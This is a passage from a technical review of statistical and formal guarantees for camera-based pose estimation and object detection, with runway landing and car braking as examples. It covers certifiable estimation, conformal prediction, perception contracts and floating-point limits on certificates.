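The perfect record on real images is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ladner and colleagues set the noise limit empirically, at 1% of the pixels, and these images may not be an independent test of it. The smaller volume also relies on the denoising step leaving every edge pixel in place.

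The paper's conclusion gives the running time as "just over a second", but the measured averages are 2.1 to 3.4 seconds. In that time, an airliner landing at 70 metres per second travels about 150 to 240 metres. A much faster version seems realistic, though, because the code runs in MATLAB on a laptop processor and the calculations would suit a graphics processor.

### Agreement and uniqueness

After a network produces an estimate, the system can compare it with the observation. In *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, Talak, Peng and Carlone (2023) worked out what this comparison must establish. Their system, C-3PO, estimates the pose of a known object from a cloud of depth points measured on its visible surface. A network locates keypoints on the object, and an optimisation step then adjusts them until the object's 3D model fits the cloud.

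Let S(X) be the set of all poses that could have produced the observation X. The true pose is in S(X) by definition. Suppose the system can verify two conditions:

- agreement: the estimate is also in S(X)
- uniqueness: any two poses in S(X) are less than δ apart.

The estimate must then be within δ of the true pose. This argument doesn't depend on how the network works or was trained. It also holds if a larger set that is easier to compute replaces S(X). Talak and colleagues measure the distance between two poses by placing the model at both and taking the largest distance from a point on either surface to the other surface. Rotating a symmetric object so that it looks the same therefore counts as no error.

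In C-3PO, an estimate passes the agreement check if every measured point lies within a small distance ε_oc of the model's surface. For uniqueness, C-3PO checks whether certain groups of keypoints lie close to measured points. For a mug, the group has to include points on the handle, because without them the mug could be facing in any direction. If the measurement noise is below ε_w, an estimate that passes both checks is wrong by at most about ε_oc + ε_w. For example, with a tolerance of 10 millimetres and noise of up to 5 millimetres, the estimate is wrong by at most about 15 millimetres.

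The theorem requires that seeing one of these groups is enough to determine the pose. Talak and colleagues consider this hard to prove and chose the groups by hand, so the guarantee holds only if their choice meets this requirement. The table shows the results, as percentages, for three objects whose pose is often ambiguous. An estimate counts as correct if its average surface error is below 5% of the object's diameter, or below 2 centimetres for the cracker box.

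| Object | Correct, all estimates | Pass agreement | Correct among these | Pass both checks | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 78 | 100 | 78 | 32 | 100 |
| Mug | 68 | 82 | 83 | 22 | 100 |
| Cracker box | 68 | 98 | 69 | 42 | 100 |

Agreement alone helps little here, because a wrong pose can fit the visible points perfectly when the informative part of the object is hidden. The two checks together removed every error, but also many correct estimates. For the cap, 78% of the estimates were correct, but the system accepted only 32%. The percentages correspond to 50 test cases per object. None of the 48 accepted estimates was wrong, but with so small a sample the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

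The agreement check can also show whether the expected object is present. Talak and colleagues trained C-3PO separately on a table, a chair, a bottle, a laptop and a skateboard, then tested each version on the other four objects. None of the resulting estimates passed the check.

### Training on the estimates that pass

Because the agreement check needs no labels, it can also select training data. C-3PO first learns from simulated objects, then continues on unlabelled measurements. At each training step it estimates the poses in a batch, checks them and reduces

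L = Σ cᵢ · Lᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if estimate i passes and 0 if it doesn't. The individual loss Lᵢ measures how badly the model fits the observed points and the adjusted keypoints. As the network improves, more estimates pass and the usable training set grows. For most objects, nearly all of them passed in the end.

On real depth images of a mustard bottle, the network trained only in simulation got no poses right. Adding the optimisation step raised the share of correct poses to 40%, and training on the accepted estimates raised it to 100%. For the cracker box, the share stopped improving with training at 68%. The loss uses only the agreement check, so wrong estimates from ambiguous views can pass the check and become training examples.

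During C-3PO's training, the check only determines which examples to include, so training doesn't guarantee anything about future images. It does increase the share of images for which the system can give a checked answer. Certified training, by contrast, puts a worst-case bound into the loss.

Later systems apply the idea to objects that are harder to describe. *CRISP* (Shi, Talak and colleagues, 2024), for example, estimates an object's shape as well as its pose. Only 6.1% of the network's raw outputs passed the agreement check. Two versions of the correction step raised this to 10.7% and 16.6%. *CRISP* also tests whether more than one shape fits the data equally well, as is typically the case for a mug whose handle is hidden.

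Yu, Talak and colleagues (2025), in *Box Pose and Shape Estimation and Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Warehouse Automation*, use two colour cameras instead of a depth sensor. They check whether the fitted box matches the outline in the image, whether each detected corner is close to where the fitted box puts it, and whether the corner's positions in the two images are geometrically compatible. Training on 50,000 unlabelled warehouse images reduced the average position error from 2.08 metres to 0.135 metres, compared with 0.111 metres for a network trained on labelled images. Passing the checks is good evidence that an estimate is correct but does not prove it, because the outline usually comes from another neural network and Yu and colleagues justify the checks by comparing their scores with known errors.

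*Part-wise Certified State Estimation of Articulated Objects from Passive Stereo* (Debonnet, Higuchi and colleagues, November 2026) extended the checks to objects with hinges. Its main example is a folding carton with eleven hinges. A check of the whole carton can miss a hidden panel in the wrong place when most of the carton fits the image well. On real images, 29 readings of the end panels were wrong by more than 10 millimetres. The check on the whole carton accepted 12 of them, and an additional check on each part accepted none.

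Self-training also reduced the error here. Training on simulated images and 30 hand-labelled ones gave a median error of 107 millimetres on the end panels, and adding the accepted estimates from unlabelled video reduced it to 8.8 millimetres. About one in forty of the accepted estimates was still more than 10 pixels off. Debonnet and colleagues state that their checks guarantee that an estimate is consistent with the images and the model, but not that it is correct, and that an error shared by both cameras can pass.

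### An integrity check for landing

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a check on the estimated positions of runway corners in LARD images. Their network predicts a position for each of the four corners, along with horizontal and vertical standard deviations for the likely error. The training loss penalises standard deviations that are too small for the actual error or needlessly large. The average corner error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, and all versions processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop. The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, so Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%.

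The check adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. It first calculates the pose that best fits the four corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. It then projects the real runway corners into the image from that pose and measures how far they land from the predicted ones. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up gives a score s, after a correction for the fitted pose. If s is too high, the system rejects the whole estimate. (The algorithm printed in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

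Four corners have eight coordinates, and fitting a pose uses up six of them. If the errors are independent and match the predicted standard deviations, s therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the chance that a good image exceeds a given s is

e^(−s/2).

A limit of 9.2 rejects 1% of good images, and a limit of 27.6 rejects one in a million. An approach from 6,000 to 280 metres at 70 metres per second takes about 82 seconds, or 2,450 images at 30 per second. The stricter limit would reject about 25 good images on each approach, but the looser one lets larger errors through. The rejection rate also depends on calibration. If the real errors are 20% larger than predicted, the stricter limit rejects about 4% of good images instead of 1%.

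In one example, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Valentin and colleagues simulated the same fault on all the validation images, and the scores were clearly higher than for normal predictions. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one type of fault, and a very large one.

The check can't detect errors that look like a different pose. For example, if all four corners shift 3 pixels to the right, turning the camera by about 0.2 degrees would produce almost the same shift. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated, and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated. Correlated errors seem quite likely because one network computes all four corners from the same image. More keypoints would help, because each adds two coordinates while the pose still has only six parameters.

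Passing the check also doesn't show how wrong the pose could be. Satellite navigation adds a protection level, a bound on the position error that allows for faults the check missed. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) develops such a bound for landing cameras. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) instead converts limits on the keypoint errors into a region that contains the pose with a stated probability. If no pose fits all the limits, the region is empty, which *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) treats as a sign that the prediction is unreliable. Similarly, if the method by Ladner and colleagues discarded every cell, at least one assumption would have to be false.

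### The price of refusing

Accuracy among accepted estimates means little without the refusal rate, because a check that rejects every estimate never accepts a wrong one. For the carton, the part check of Debonnet and colleagues reduced the 90th-percentile error of end-panel measurements from 59 to 6.6 millimetres by rejecting all but 16 of 90 readings. A looser version kept up to 31, but three of those were more than 10 millimetres off. Ladner and colleagues' method usually returns a set of poses, but a set too large to steer by has the same effect as a refusal.

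How often the system has a recent accepted reading depends on the timing of refusals as well as their number. Over the full carton recordings, 13% of the end-panel readings passed. If refusals were independent, a camera taking 10 images per second would have an accepted reading less than two seconds old about 94% of the time. The actual figure was 48%, because refusals come in long runs. Their causes, such as a hand in front of the carton, last for many images. Fog or low sun would probably have the same effect on a landing camera.

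During a run of refusals, the carton system keeps the last accepted angle of a hidden part and misses any movement until the part is visible again. That may be acceptable for a carton, but a landing aircraft travels 140 metres in two seconds. It would need another source of position, or a safe way to abandon the landing, that remains available for at least as long as the longest run of refusals.

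## Guarantees calibrated on held-out images

Conformal prediction doesn't refuse difficult images. It enlarges every predicted box by a margin that engineers calculate from the detector's errors on held-out images.

### From 999 errors to one margin

Suppose engineers have 999 labelled runway images that played no part in training. They run the detector on each one and measure how far the box would have to grow to contain the whole runway. If the predicted edges are x̂₀ (left), ŷ₀ (top), x̂₁ (right) and ŷ₁ (bottom), and the true edges are the same letters without hats, the score is

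s = max(x̂₀ − x₀, ŷ₀ − y₀, x₁ − x̂₁, y₁ − ŷ₁).

If the left edge cuts off 3 pixels of runway, the bottom edge cuts off 5, and the other two edges lie outside the runway, the score is 5.

The engineers then sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate they accept. For n = 999 and α = 0.05, this is the 950th score. If that score is 8, the software enlarges every future box by 8 pixels on each side.

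A new image has a score too, although nobody can measure it in flight. Among all 1,000 scores, it is equally likely to take any position. The margin is large enough if it takes one of the first 950, which has a probability of 95%. In general, if no two scores are equal,

1 − α ≤ P(the enlarged box contains the true box) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The method relies on exchangeability to make the new image's score equally likely to fall at any position in the list. Exchangeability means that reordering the 1,000 images would not change their joint probability distribution. If 999 images show clear days and the new one shows fog, its score is more likely to be near the top of the list, and the guarantee no longer holds.

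The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) gives the distribution of coverage for a single set. With 999 images, its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so most sets give coverage between 93.6% and 96.4%. Engineers who want to be 95% sure that their set gives at least 95% coverage can use roughly the 961st score instead of the 950th. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an algorithm that chooses classification thresholds in a similar way.

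Yang and Pavone warn that exchangeability typically fails when the calibration images come from a single video, because neighbouring frames resemble one another. So 999 frames of one landing cannot replace 999 separate images. Engineers could treat each approach as one example and use the score of its worst frame, but they would need 999 recorded approaches.

### Margins around a runway

Zouzou and colleagues calibrated a separate margin for each edge of the box. If each edge fails with probability at most α/4, the whole box fails with probability at most α, however the four errors are related. They targeted 70% coverage for the whole box, so each edge needed 92.5%. Measured coverage was 74% to 77%, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side.

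Without margins, a YOLOv5 detector scored 96.9 out of 100 on the usual measure, but only 0.8 when a correct box also had to contain the whole runway, because its boxes nearly always cut part of it off. Adding margins raised the stricter score to 56.9 and lowered the usual one to 92.7. But a target of 70% still allows three failures in ten, and a higher target needs wider margins.

A fixed margin works poorly for distant runways. Adding 9 pixels on every side enlarges a 10-by-7-pixel box to 28 by 25 pixels, which is ten times the area. Zouzou and colleagues also tried margins proportional to the size of the box, which gave nearly the same coverage.

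Another option is to scale the margin by the detector's own estimate of its uncertainty. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) did this for three driving datasets in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*. On KITTI, this raised the IoU between the enlarged box and the true one from 75.0% to 80.4%. The target coverage was 90% for each edge, which guarantees only 60% for the whole box. Measured whole-box coverage was 69% to 75%.

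For their test on the CODA dataset, Ries and colleagues used a detector trained on another dataset, but they appear to have calibrated the margins on CODA itself, so the test doesn't show what happens when exchangeability fails. Coverage was well above the guaranteed 60%, which illustrates that only the calibration images, not the training images, have to match future ones. Engineers could therefore train a runway detector on rendered images and calibrate it on real ones, though they would need more than LARD's 103 real video frames.

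### Objects without a box

Unlike ordinary regression, which always produces a number to add a margin to, a detector may miss the object and leave no box to enlarge. If it finds 90% of runways and the enlarged boxes contain 95% of those, only 85.5% of all runways are inside a box.

According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing methods account for missed objects in one of two ways. Some calibrate the confidence threshold so that the detector keeps enough boxes. Others leave the threshold fixed and enlarge the remaining boxes until they cover the missed objects, which can't work if no boxes remain in an image. In a study of railway signals, two of three detectors could not reach the target for this reason.

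Images with several objects also require a rule for matching predicted boxes to true objects before any error can be measured. Misses, misplaced boxes and wrong classes each have a separate error rate to control.

### Controlling several errors in sequence

If an image contains five pedestrians and the detector misses one, counting the whole image as a failure may be too strict. Conformal risk control allows partial failures. It uses a loss between 0 and B, for instance the share of objects that the boxes don't contain, and a setting λ, such as the margin, for which larger values never increase the loss. It then chooses the smallest λ with

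(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding B treats the new image as if it had the largest possible loss. The expected loss on that image is then at most α. With 999 images, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the calibration losses may add up to at most 49. If each loss is 0 or 1, this allows at most 49 failures and requires at least 950 successes, the same margin as before.

A detector has at least three settings to calibrate: the confidence threshold, the margin and the rule for listing possible classes. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the threshold first and the other two afterwards, all on the same images. Reusing the images is a problem because the threshold has been tuned to them but not to a new image.

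They solve this by computing two thresholds. The cautious one assumes that the new image has the largest possible loss, and the optimistic one assumes that it has none. The threshold based on the image's actual loss would lie somewhere between them. To err on the safe side in both steps, they calibrate the margin with the optimistic threshold and apply the cautious one to new images. The optimistic threshold keeps fewer boxes, which makes the calibration losses larger and the margin wider, while the cautious threshold keeps more boxes.

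The proof requires that keeping an extra box never increases the loss. In practice it can, because the extra box may replace an object's current match and cover the object less well. Andéol and colleagues therefore replace the loss with an upper bound that never increases when a box is added, which makes the final boxes somewhat larger.

They tested the method on COCO, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They allowed an expected loss of 5% for location and 5% for class, or 10% combined. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, the best settings gave a combined loss of 8% to 10%. When the loss counted every object that wasn't completely inside its box, the boxes' sides had to grow by 58% on average. When it counted only the share of each object's area left outside, 6% was enough. Only the first loss is really suitable for landing, where a missing corner can spoil the pose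 estimate.

The matching rule had an even larger effect. The table shows the best results for each rule with DETR.

| How the method matches boxes to objects | Average growth of box sides | Classes listed per box, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised IoU | × 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Smallest margin needed | × 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest probability for the true class | × 15.2 | 1.0 |
| Mixture of margin and class | × 1.40 | 8.7 |

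Matching by location often pairs an object with a box of the wrong class, so the list of classes has to be long. Matching by class can pair the object with a distant box, which then has to be made far larger. All four matching rules give the same guarantee, which allows a box 29 times too wide.

The method also doesn't limit false detections. In these tests it kept 19 or 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss, though COCO images contain roughly seven labelled objects on average. For a landing aircraft, falsely detecting a runway on a nearby road could be as dangerous as missing the real one. False detections are hard to control because keeping more boxes reduces misses but adds false alarms, so a loss that combines the two can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) handles such losses. On COCO, its method had an average loss of 0.31 against a target of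 0.33, but the test established a weaker condition than the exact guarantee needs.

### Class first, then box

Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, calibrate a separate margin for each class, so that the guarantee holds for pedestrians and buses individually. If the detector gets the class wrong, the software would use the wrong margin, so they also calibrate a list of classes that contains the true one with 99% probability and use the largest margin of any class on the list. With a target of 90% for the box, the combined guarantee is 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1%.

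Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the two steps fail independently. Ries and colleagues object that distance, occlusion and poor image quality make both steps harder at once, and they show that the result still holds if the two successes are positively correlated. The assumption makes little difference here. The steps fail at most 1% and 10% of the time, so both succeed at least 89% of the time, however the failures are related.

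On COCO, the simplest version of the box step covered 88% to 89% of objects with four different detectors, close to the 90% target. The interval for each edge averaged 42 to 62 pixels wide and was narrower for better detectors. Two popular uncertainty estimates without conformal calibration covered only 21% and 8%. These figures exclude objects the detectors missed, because Timans and colleagues guarantee nothing about them.

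### From keypoints to a pose

Yang and Pavone extend the guarantee from the image to the pose. Their network produces a heatmap for each keypoint of a known object. For each heatmap, they multiply the peak's probability p by its distance in pixels from the true keypoint, and the largest product is the image's score. If calibration gives a limit q, every keypoint in a new image should lie within q/p pixels of its peak. With q = 2, a confident peak of 0.5 gives a radius of 4 pixels, and an uncertain peak of 0.1 gives a radius of 20. Because the score is the largest product, one limit covers all the keypoints without dividing α among them.

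Any pose that puts every keypoint inside its circle could be the true one. The set of all these poses is as likely to contain the true pose as the circles are to contain the keypoints. To get a single estimate, the method repeatedly picks points in three of the circles, solves for the pose and averages the results. An optimisation that takes about 8 seconds then bounds the distance from this average to any pose in the set.

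With 200 calibration images and a target of 90%, coverage was around 90% for all eight objects tested. The 200 images were also among the 1,214 test images, so the test was not fully independent. The error bounds were reasonably tight for most images, but for some the bound on the rotation error was 180 degrees, which rules out no rotation. The egg box also had about 90% coverage, but its average pose met the accuracy criterion in fewer than 0.2% of images.

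Yang and Pavone consider the calibration and test images exchangeable because the dataset's creators divided the hemisphere above the objects into equal pieces and took at most one image from each. A camera on a landing aircraft would not capture views from all directions equally often, so its calibration images would need to match the distribution of views on approach.

### What an average hides

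Suppose 90% of approaches have good light and 10% have a low sun. If the margin works on 99% of the first group and 59% of the second, overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. This meets a 95% guarantee, even though the margin fails on 41% of approaches into a low sun. *ReCIRC* (2026) describes the same problem in risk control, where one setting can overprotect easy images and leave difficult ones far above the target risk. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that a method can meet its target without ever covering a rare type of defect.

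Andéol and colleagues note that the 95% guarantee cannot hold for every individual image without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate each group of images separately if they know the groups in advance and have enough images of each. For 95% coverage, a group needs at least 19 images, because with fewer, no finite margin guarantees that coverage. With exactly 19, the margin is the largest error among them.

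Coverage can also fall when the mix of images changes. If half of all approaches had a low sun, the same margin would cover only 79%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage failed when only the proportions of the classes changed. The system can also cause the change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating the margins may alter how the controllers behave, which would change the distribution of future errors. For example, an autopilot that relies more on its camera might fly different approaches and record different images.

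### Correcting for a change in conditions

When engineers know how the mix has changed, they can give each calibration image a weight. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight as

w(x) = (probability of x in the new conditions)/(probability of x in the calibration set).

In the low-sun example, the share of such approaches rises from 10% to 50%, so each of these images gets a weight of 5 and each of the others about 0.56. The method then takes a weighted quantile of the scores. This makes the coverage valid again if the weights are right and the relation between images and true boxes has not changed. The calibration set must also include the new conditions. For example, weighting cannot correct for snow if the set has no images of it.

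For gradual changes, the same source describes giving recent scores more weight. Engineers don't need to know what is changing, but they do need a steady supply of new images with known true boxes. In an aircraft, those boxes would have to come from another positioning system or from labelling after the flight.

A more cautious approach allows for any change up to a certain size. Let ρ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the old and new distributions. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a problem unrelated to vision, that coverage is still at least 1 − α − ρ. If ρ is at most 0.02, calibrating for 97% coverage ensures at least 95%. In the low-sun example, ρ is 0.4, so the bound is only 55%, although the actual coverage is 79%. The value of ρ also needs justification, which is hard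 to provide for weather and airports that nobody has sampled.

A method by Gibbs and colleagues protects against a family of changes chosen in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that this requires precise knowledge of the changes to expect, and reports that the method's prediction sets were significantly larger than necessary. Given a Lipschitz constant L for the box edges, adding L · ε to the margin can protect against small deliberate changes to the pixels. It covers every change of length ε, as long as the detector keeps the same box.

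### Three million landings without a failure

Safety requirements are often much stricter than 95%, and testing for rare failures takes a very large number of trials. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)^N. To rule out a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence, N must be large enough to make this chance at most 5%:

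N ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and showing one in a billion takes about 3 billion. If each landing counts as one trial, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft making six landings a day would need 500 days for the first target and about 1,370 years for the second.

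If one trial fails, the required number of trials rises to about 4.7/p, so the fleet would need 4.7 million landings for the first target. Retraining the network produces a different system, so the count starts again. Here too, video frames can't replace separate landings.

Conformal prediction also needs at least 999,999 calibration images to guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a million. With exactly that many, the margin is the largest error in the set. If the detector misses the runway in even one image, that error is infinite and no finite margin is large enough.

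### Bounds from the training images

A generalisation bound tries to limit a network's error on future images using only its error on the training images. In its simplest form, for an error rate between 0 and 1, it holds with probability 1 − δ that

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where n is the number of independent training images and M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A network with 8.7 million parameters of 32 bits each, the size of Brückner and colleagues' YOLOv3-tiny, has 2^278,400,000 possible versions. With the 14,433 training images of the first LARD dataset, the square root is about 82. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless.

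Held-out images work much better because the network is fixed before the test, so M is 1. With 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, the square root is only 0.04. More refined bounds measure a network's complexity in other ways, but Andéol and colleagues say they are often too loose for industrial use and note that object detection lacks a theoretical framework for them. Like conformal prediction, these bounds assume that future images come from the same distribution.

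### Training for smaller margins

Calibration gives any detector the requested coverage, so the purpose of training is to make the margins small. One method that Timans and colleagues tested adds outputs that predict a low and a high quantile for each edge. For the 95th percentile, the training loss penalizes an estimate that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Calibration then corrects any remaining error in the quantiles. This method covered small and large objects more evenly than fixed margins did, but its intervals were slightly wider.

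*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) goes further and trains the network on the risk-control objective. The network had to mark tumours in medical images without missing more than a chosen share of their pixels. Two conventionally trained versions also met that limit after calibration, but the new method produced 23% to 42% fewer false positives on average. As in certified training, the guarantee comes from a separate step after training, so it remains valid even if training goes badly. Training a detector this way would require handling the sudden jumps that matching and NMS cause.

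## From a bounded error to a safe vehicle or aircraft

A guarantee on the estimated distance or pose doesn't by itself make a vehicle safe. A controller acts on the estimate, the vehicle moves, and the camera takes its next image from a new position. Whether an error of 2 metres matters depends on the speed, the space left and how the controller uses the estimate.

### A contract between the camera and the brakes

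Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Full braking slows it by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 7.93) ≈ 25.2 metres to stop. The camera takes 20 images per second, so the car travels 1 metre between images. Once the estimated distance is at or below a threshold, the controller brakes fully and keeps braking.

With perfect estimates, a threshold of 26.2 metres is enough, because a car just beyond it in one image still has 25.2 metres left in the next. If the estimate can be up to 2 metres too high, the threshold has to be 28.2 metres. With that threshold, an estimate 2 metres too low makes the car stop 5 metres early.

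The permitted error can also depend on the distance. An error of 10% is 6 metres when the obstacle is 60 metres away, but the car doesn't need to brake yet. It needs to brake at 26.2 metres, where the error is only 2.6 metres, so a threshold of 28.8 metres is enough. A single limit of 6 metres for all distances would require a threshold of 32.2 metres.

A perception contract puts this into a general form. It assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of estimates that the perception system may return. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions:

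- conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x in R and all conditions e
- correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x).

The perception system is h, e stands for conditions such as light and weather, g is the controller, and f gives the vehicle's next state. R is a set of safe states that the vehicle must not leave. If the vehicle starts in R, conformance guarantees that the first estimate is in M(x). Correctness then guarantees that the vehicle stays in R until the next image, when the same argument applies.

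Only the conformance condition involves the network. Engineers can prove correctness with existing methods from control theory, and a sound error bound for every pose in a region would prove conformance.

### A landing that mostly keeps its contract

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried this on a simulated landing from 2.3 kilometres out. The combination of a key-point network and a geometric solver is far too complex for current verifiers, so they inferred the contract from about 40,000 simulated observations, aiming to cover at least 90% of the estimates. They then calculated everywhere the aircraft could go if all estimates obeyed the contract. If the aircraft could leave its safe corridor, the program split the starting positions into smaller ranges, removed some of the lighting conditions and tried again.

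After 12 rounds, the calculated paths stayed inside the corridor, and the contract covered 92.4% of the sampled estimates. The program had excluded very dim and very bright light, as expected. It had also excluded a range of sun angles in nearly normal light because glare hid the key points, though the same angles caused no trouble in dimmer light. Excluding conditions this way is useful for finding the limits of an operating domain. In simulation, 8 of 10 approaches in the excluded conditions left the corridor, while all 30 in the permitted conditions stayed inside.

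The theorem requires the estimate to obey the contract every time. In those 30 safe approaches, it did so in 98.6% of about 30,000 observations, which means it broke the contract about 14 times per approach. The safe landings are therefore test results and don't confirm the proof. The aircraft also flew at only 10 metres per second, a seventh of an airliner's landing speed.

### Controllers that expect bad estimates

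In operation, the controller receives the estimate but not the true state, so it needs the contract in reverse, as a bound on the true state given the estimate. With errors of up to 10% of the true distance, an estimate of 30 metres could come from any true distance between 27.3 and 33.3 metres. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes a learned map from each estimate to its possible error, which the controller can allow for.

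Miao and colleagues learn the set of possible true states and give the existing controller the riskiest one, here 27.3 metres. They tested this on 45 cruise-control simulations that had ended in a safety violation with ordinary camera perception. The correction kept 33 of them safe and made the trips only 2.8% longer on average. In the other 12, the learned set may have missed the true state.

One can also train the controller itself to tolerate such errors. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) first samples pairs of true and perceived states, then fits a Gaussian process (a statistical model that predicts both a value and its uncertainty) to them. For each perceived state, the Gaussian process estimates how large the error tends to be and returns an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability.

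The program then trains a neural controller together with a barrier function, which marks the edge of the safe region. The controller has to keep the vehicle on the safe side for every state in the ellipsoid. If the program finds no such controller, it collects more samples to shrink the ellipsoids. When two very different states look the same on camera, more samples don't help, and the program lists the perceived states that cause the problem.

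Certified training changes the detector to make a proof possible, whereas this method changes only the controller. The method only needs to run the detector, so the detector's size hardly matters. However, the guarantee is weaker because it depends on the statistical model of the errors being right.

### A braking proof, cell by cell

Akinwande and colleagues used their learned camera model to prove the safety of whole braking manoeuvres. The car starts up to 60 metres from an obstacle, at up to 30 metres per second. One network reads the distance from each image, and another turns the distance and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. The distance d and speed v then change every 0.05 seconds:

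d ← d − 0.05v and v ← v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

The car has to stop before d reaches zero. The team divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. For each cell, the program first simulates thousands of random starts and marks the whole cell as unsafe if any of them ends in a crash.

For the remaining cells, the program bounds all the images the camera model can produce, then all the distance readings, commands and next states, and repeats this step by step. The bounds widen over successive steps. The program can split the cell to tighten them, or work backwards from a crash to find all states that could lead to one. If none of those states lies within the forward bounds, the cell is safe. Working backwards settled most of the cells, including 4,216 of the 4,677 safe ones in the colour test.

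| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | New procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | New procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than a third of the cells are unsafe, but few of them are unsafe because of the camera. By the formulas above, about 3,300 cells contain a start from which a crash is unavoidable, even with full braking from the first image. The greyscale system is therefore close to the best any controller could do. Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the program hadn't reached yet.

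The choice of network matters more. In about 10 hours of computing, the team verified 120 cells with a convolutional network whose average distance error was 0.38 metres, but only 10 with an attention network whose error was 0.17 metres. The more accurate network was much harder to verify. The colour results in the table use the convolutional network. Only the height of the sun varies, so the proof doesn't cover rain, fog or dirt.

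### When the same error repeats

Per-image guarantees don't limit how many bad images come in a row. Suppose a detector badly overestimates the distance in 1% of images, and five bad images in a row use up the car's spare distance. If the errors were independent, the chance that five given consecutive images are all bad would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the bad images instead come in runs of 100, each caused by 5 seconds of low sun, the error rate is still 1%, but that chance is 0.96%, almost a hundred million times higher.

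Small errors can also matter when they all go in the same direction. If every box is 9% too narrow, its IoU can still be 0.91, which passes most tests, but a distance calculated from its width is always about 10% too large. Averaging over many images removes random noise but not this bias.

Contracts and closed-loop proofs cover repeated errors because they allow for the worst permitted estimate at every step. In Akinwande and colleagues' proof, the sun can be at any height in each image, so the proof covers the case where it stays at the worst height throughout. The proof also covers the impossible case where the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second, which makes the proof harder without making the car safer.

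### The network on the vehicle's computer

Most certificates do not account for the rounding in a deployed network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that uses exact arithmetic. On three image classifiers, a search found certified images that the rounded network classified differently after a change of length 0.00000004 to 0.000002. The search found no false certificates at the perturbation sizes that researchers normally certify.

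Rounding can make certificates false if someone chooses the weights to exploit it. Murray added about a million to every value in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In the usual 32-bit format, however, neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a classifier of colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

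Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant doesn't help. Murray calculates a separate limit r on the effect of rounding and accepts an image only if its margin exceeds L · ε + r. This takes milliseconds and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested. So far it works only for fully connected classifiers, and the theory excludes the sigmoid function, which many detectors use for their scores.

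Compression changes the network much more than rounding does. Engineers often convert weights to 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, each can change by up to about 0.004. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 could be off by almost 4, although most of these errors normally cancel. A certificate for the original network doesn't apply to the compressed one unless it allows for such changes, so the verifier should analyse the compressed version.

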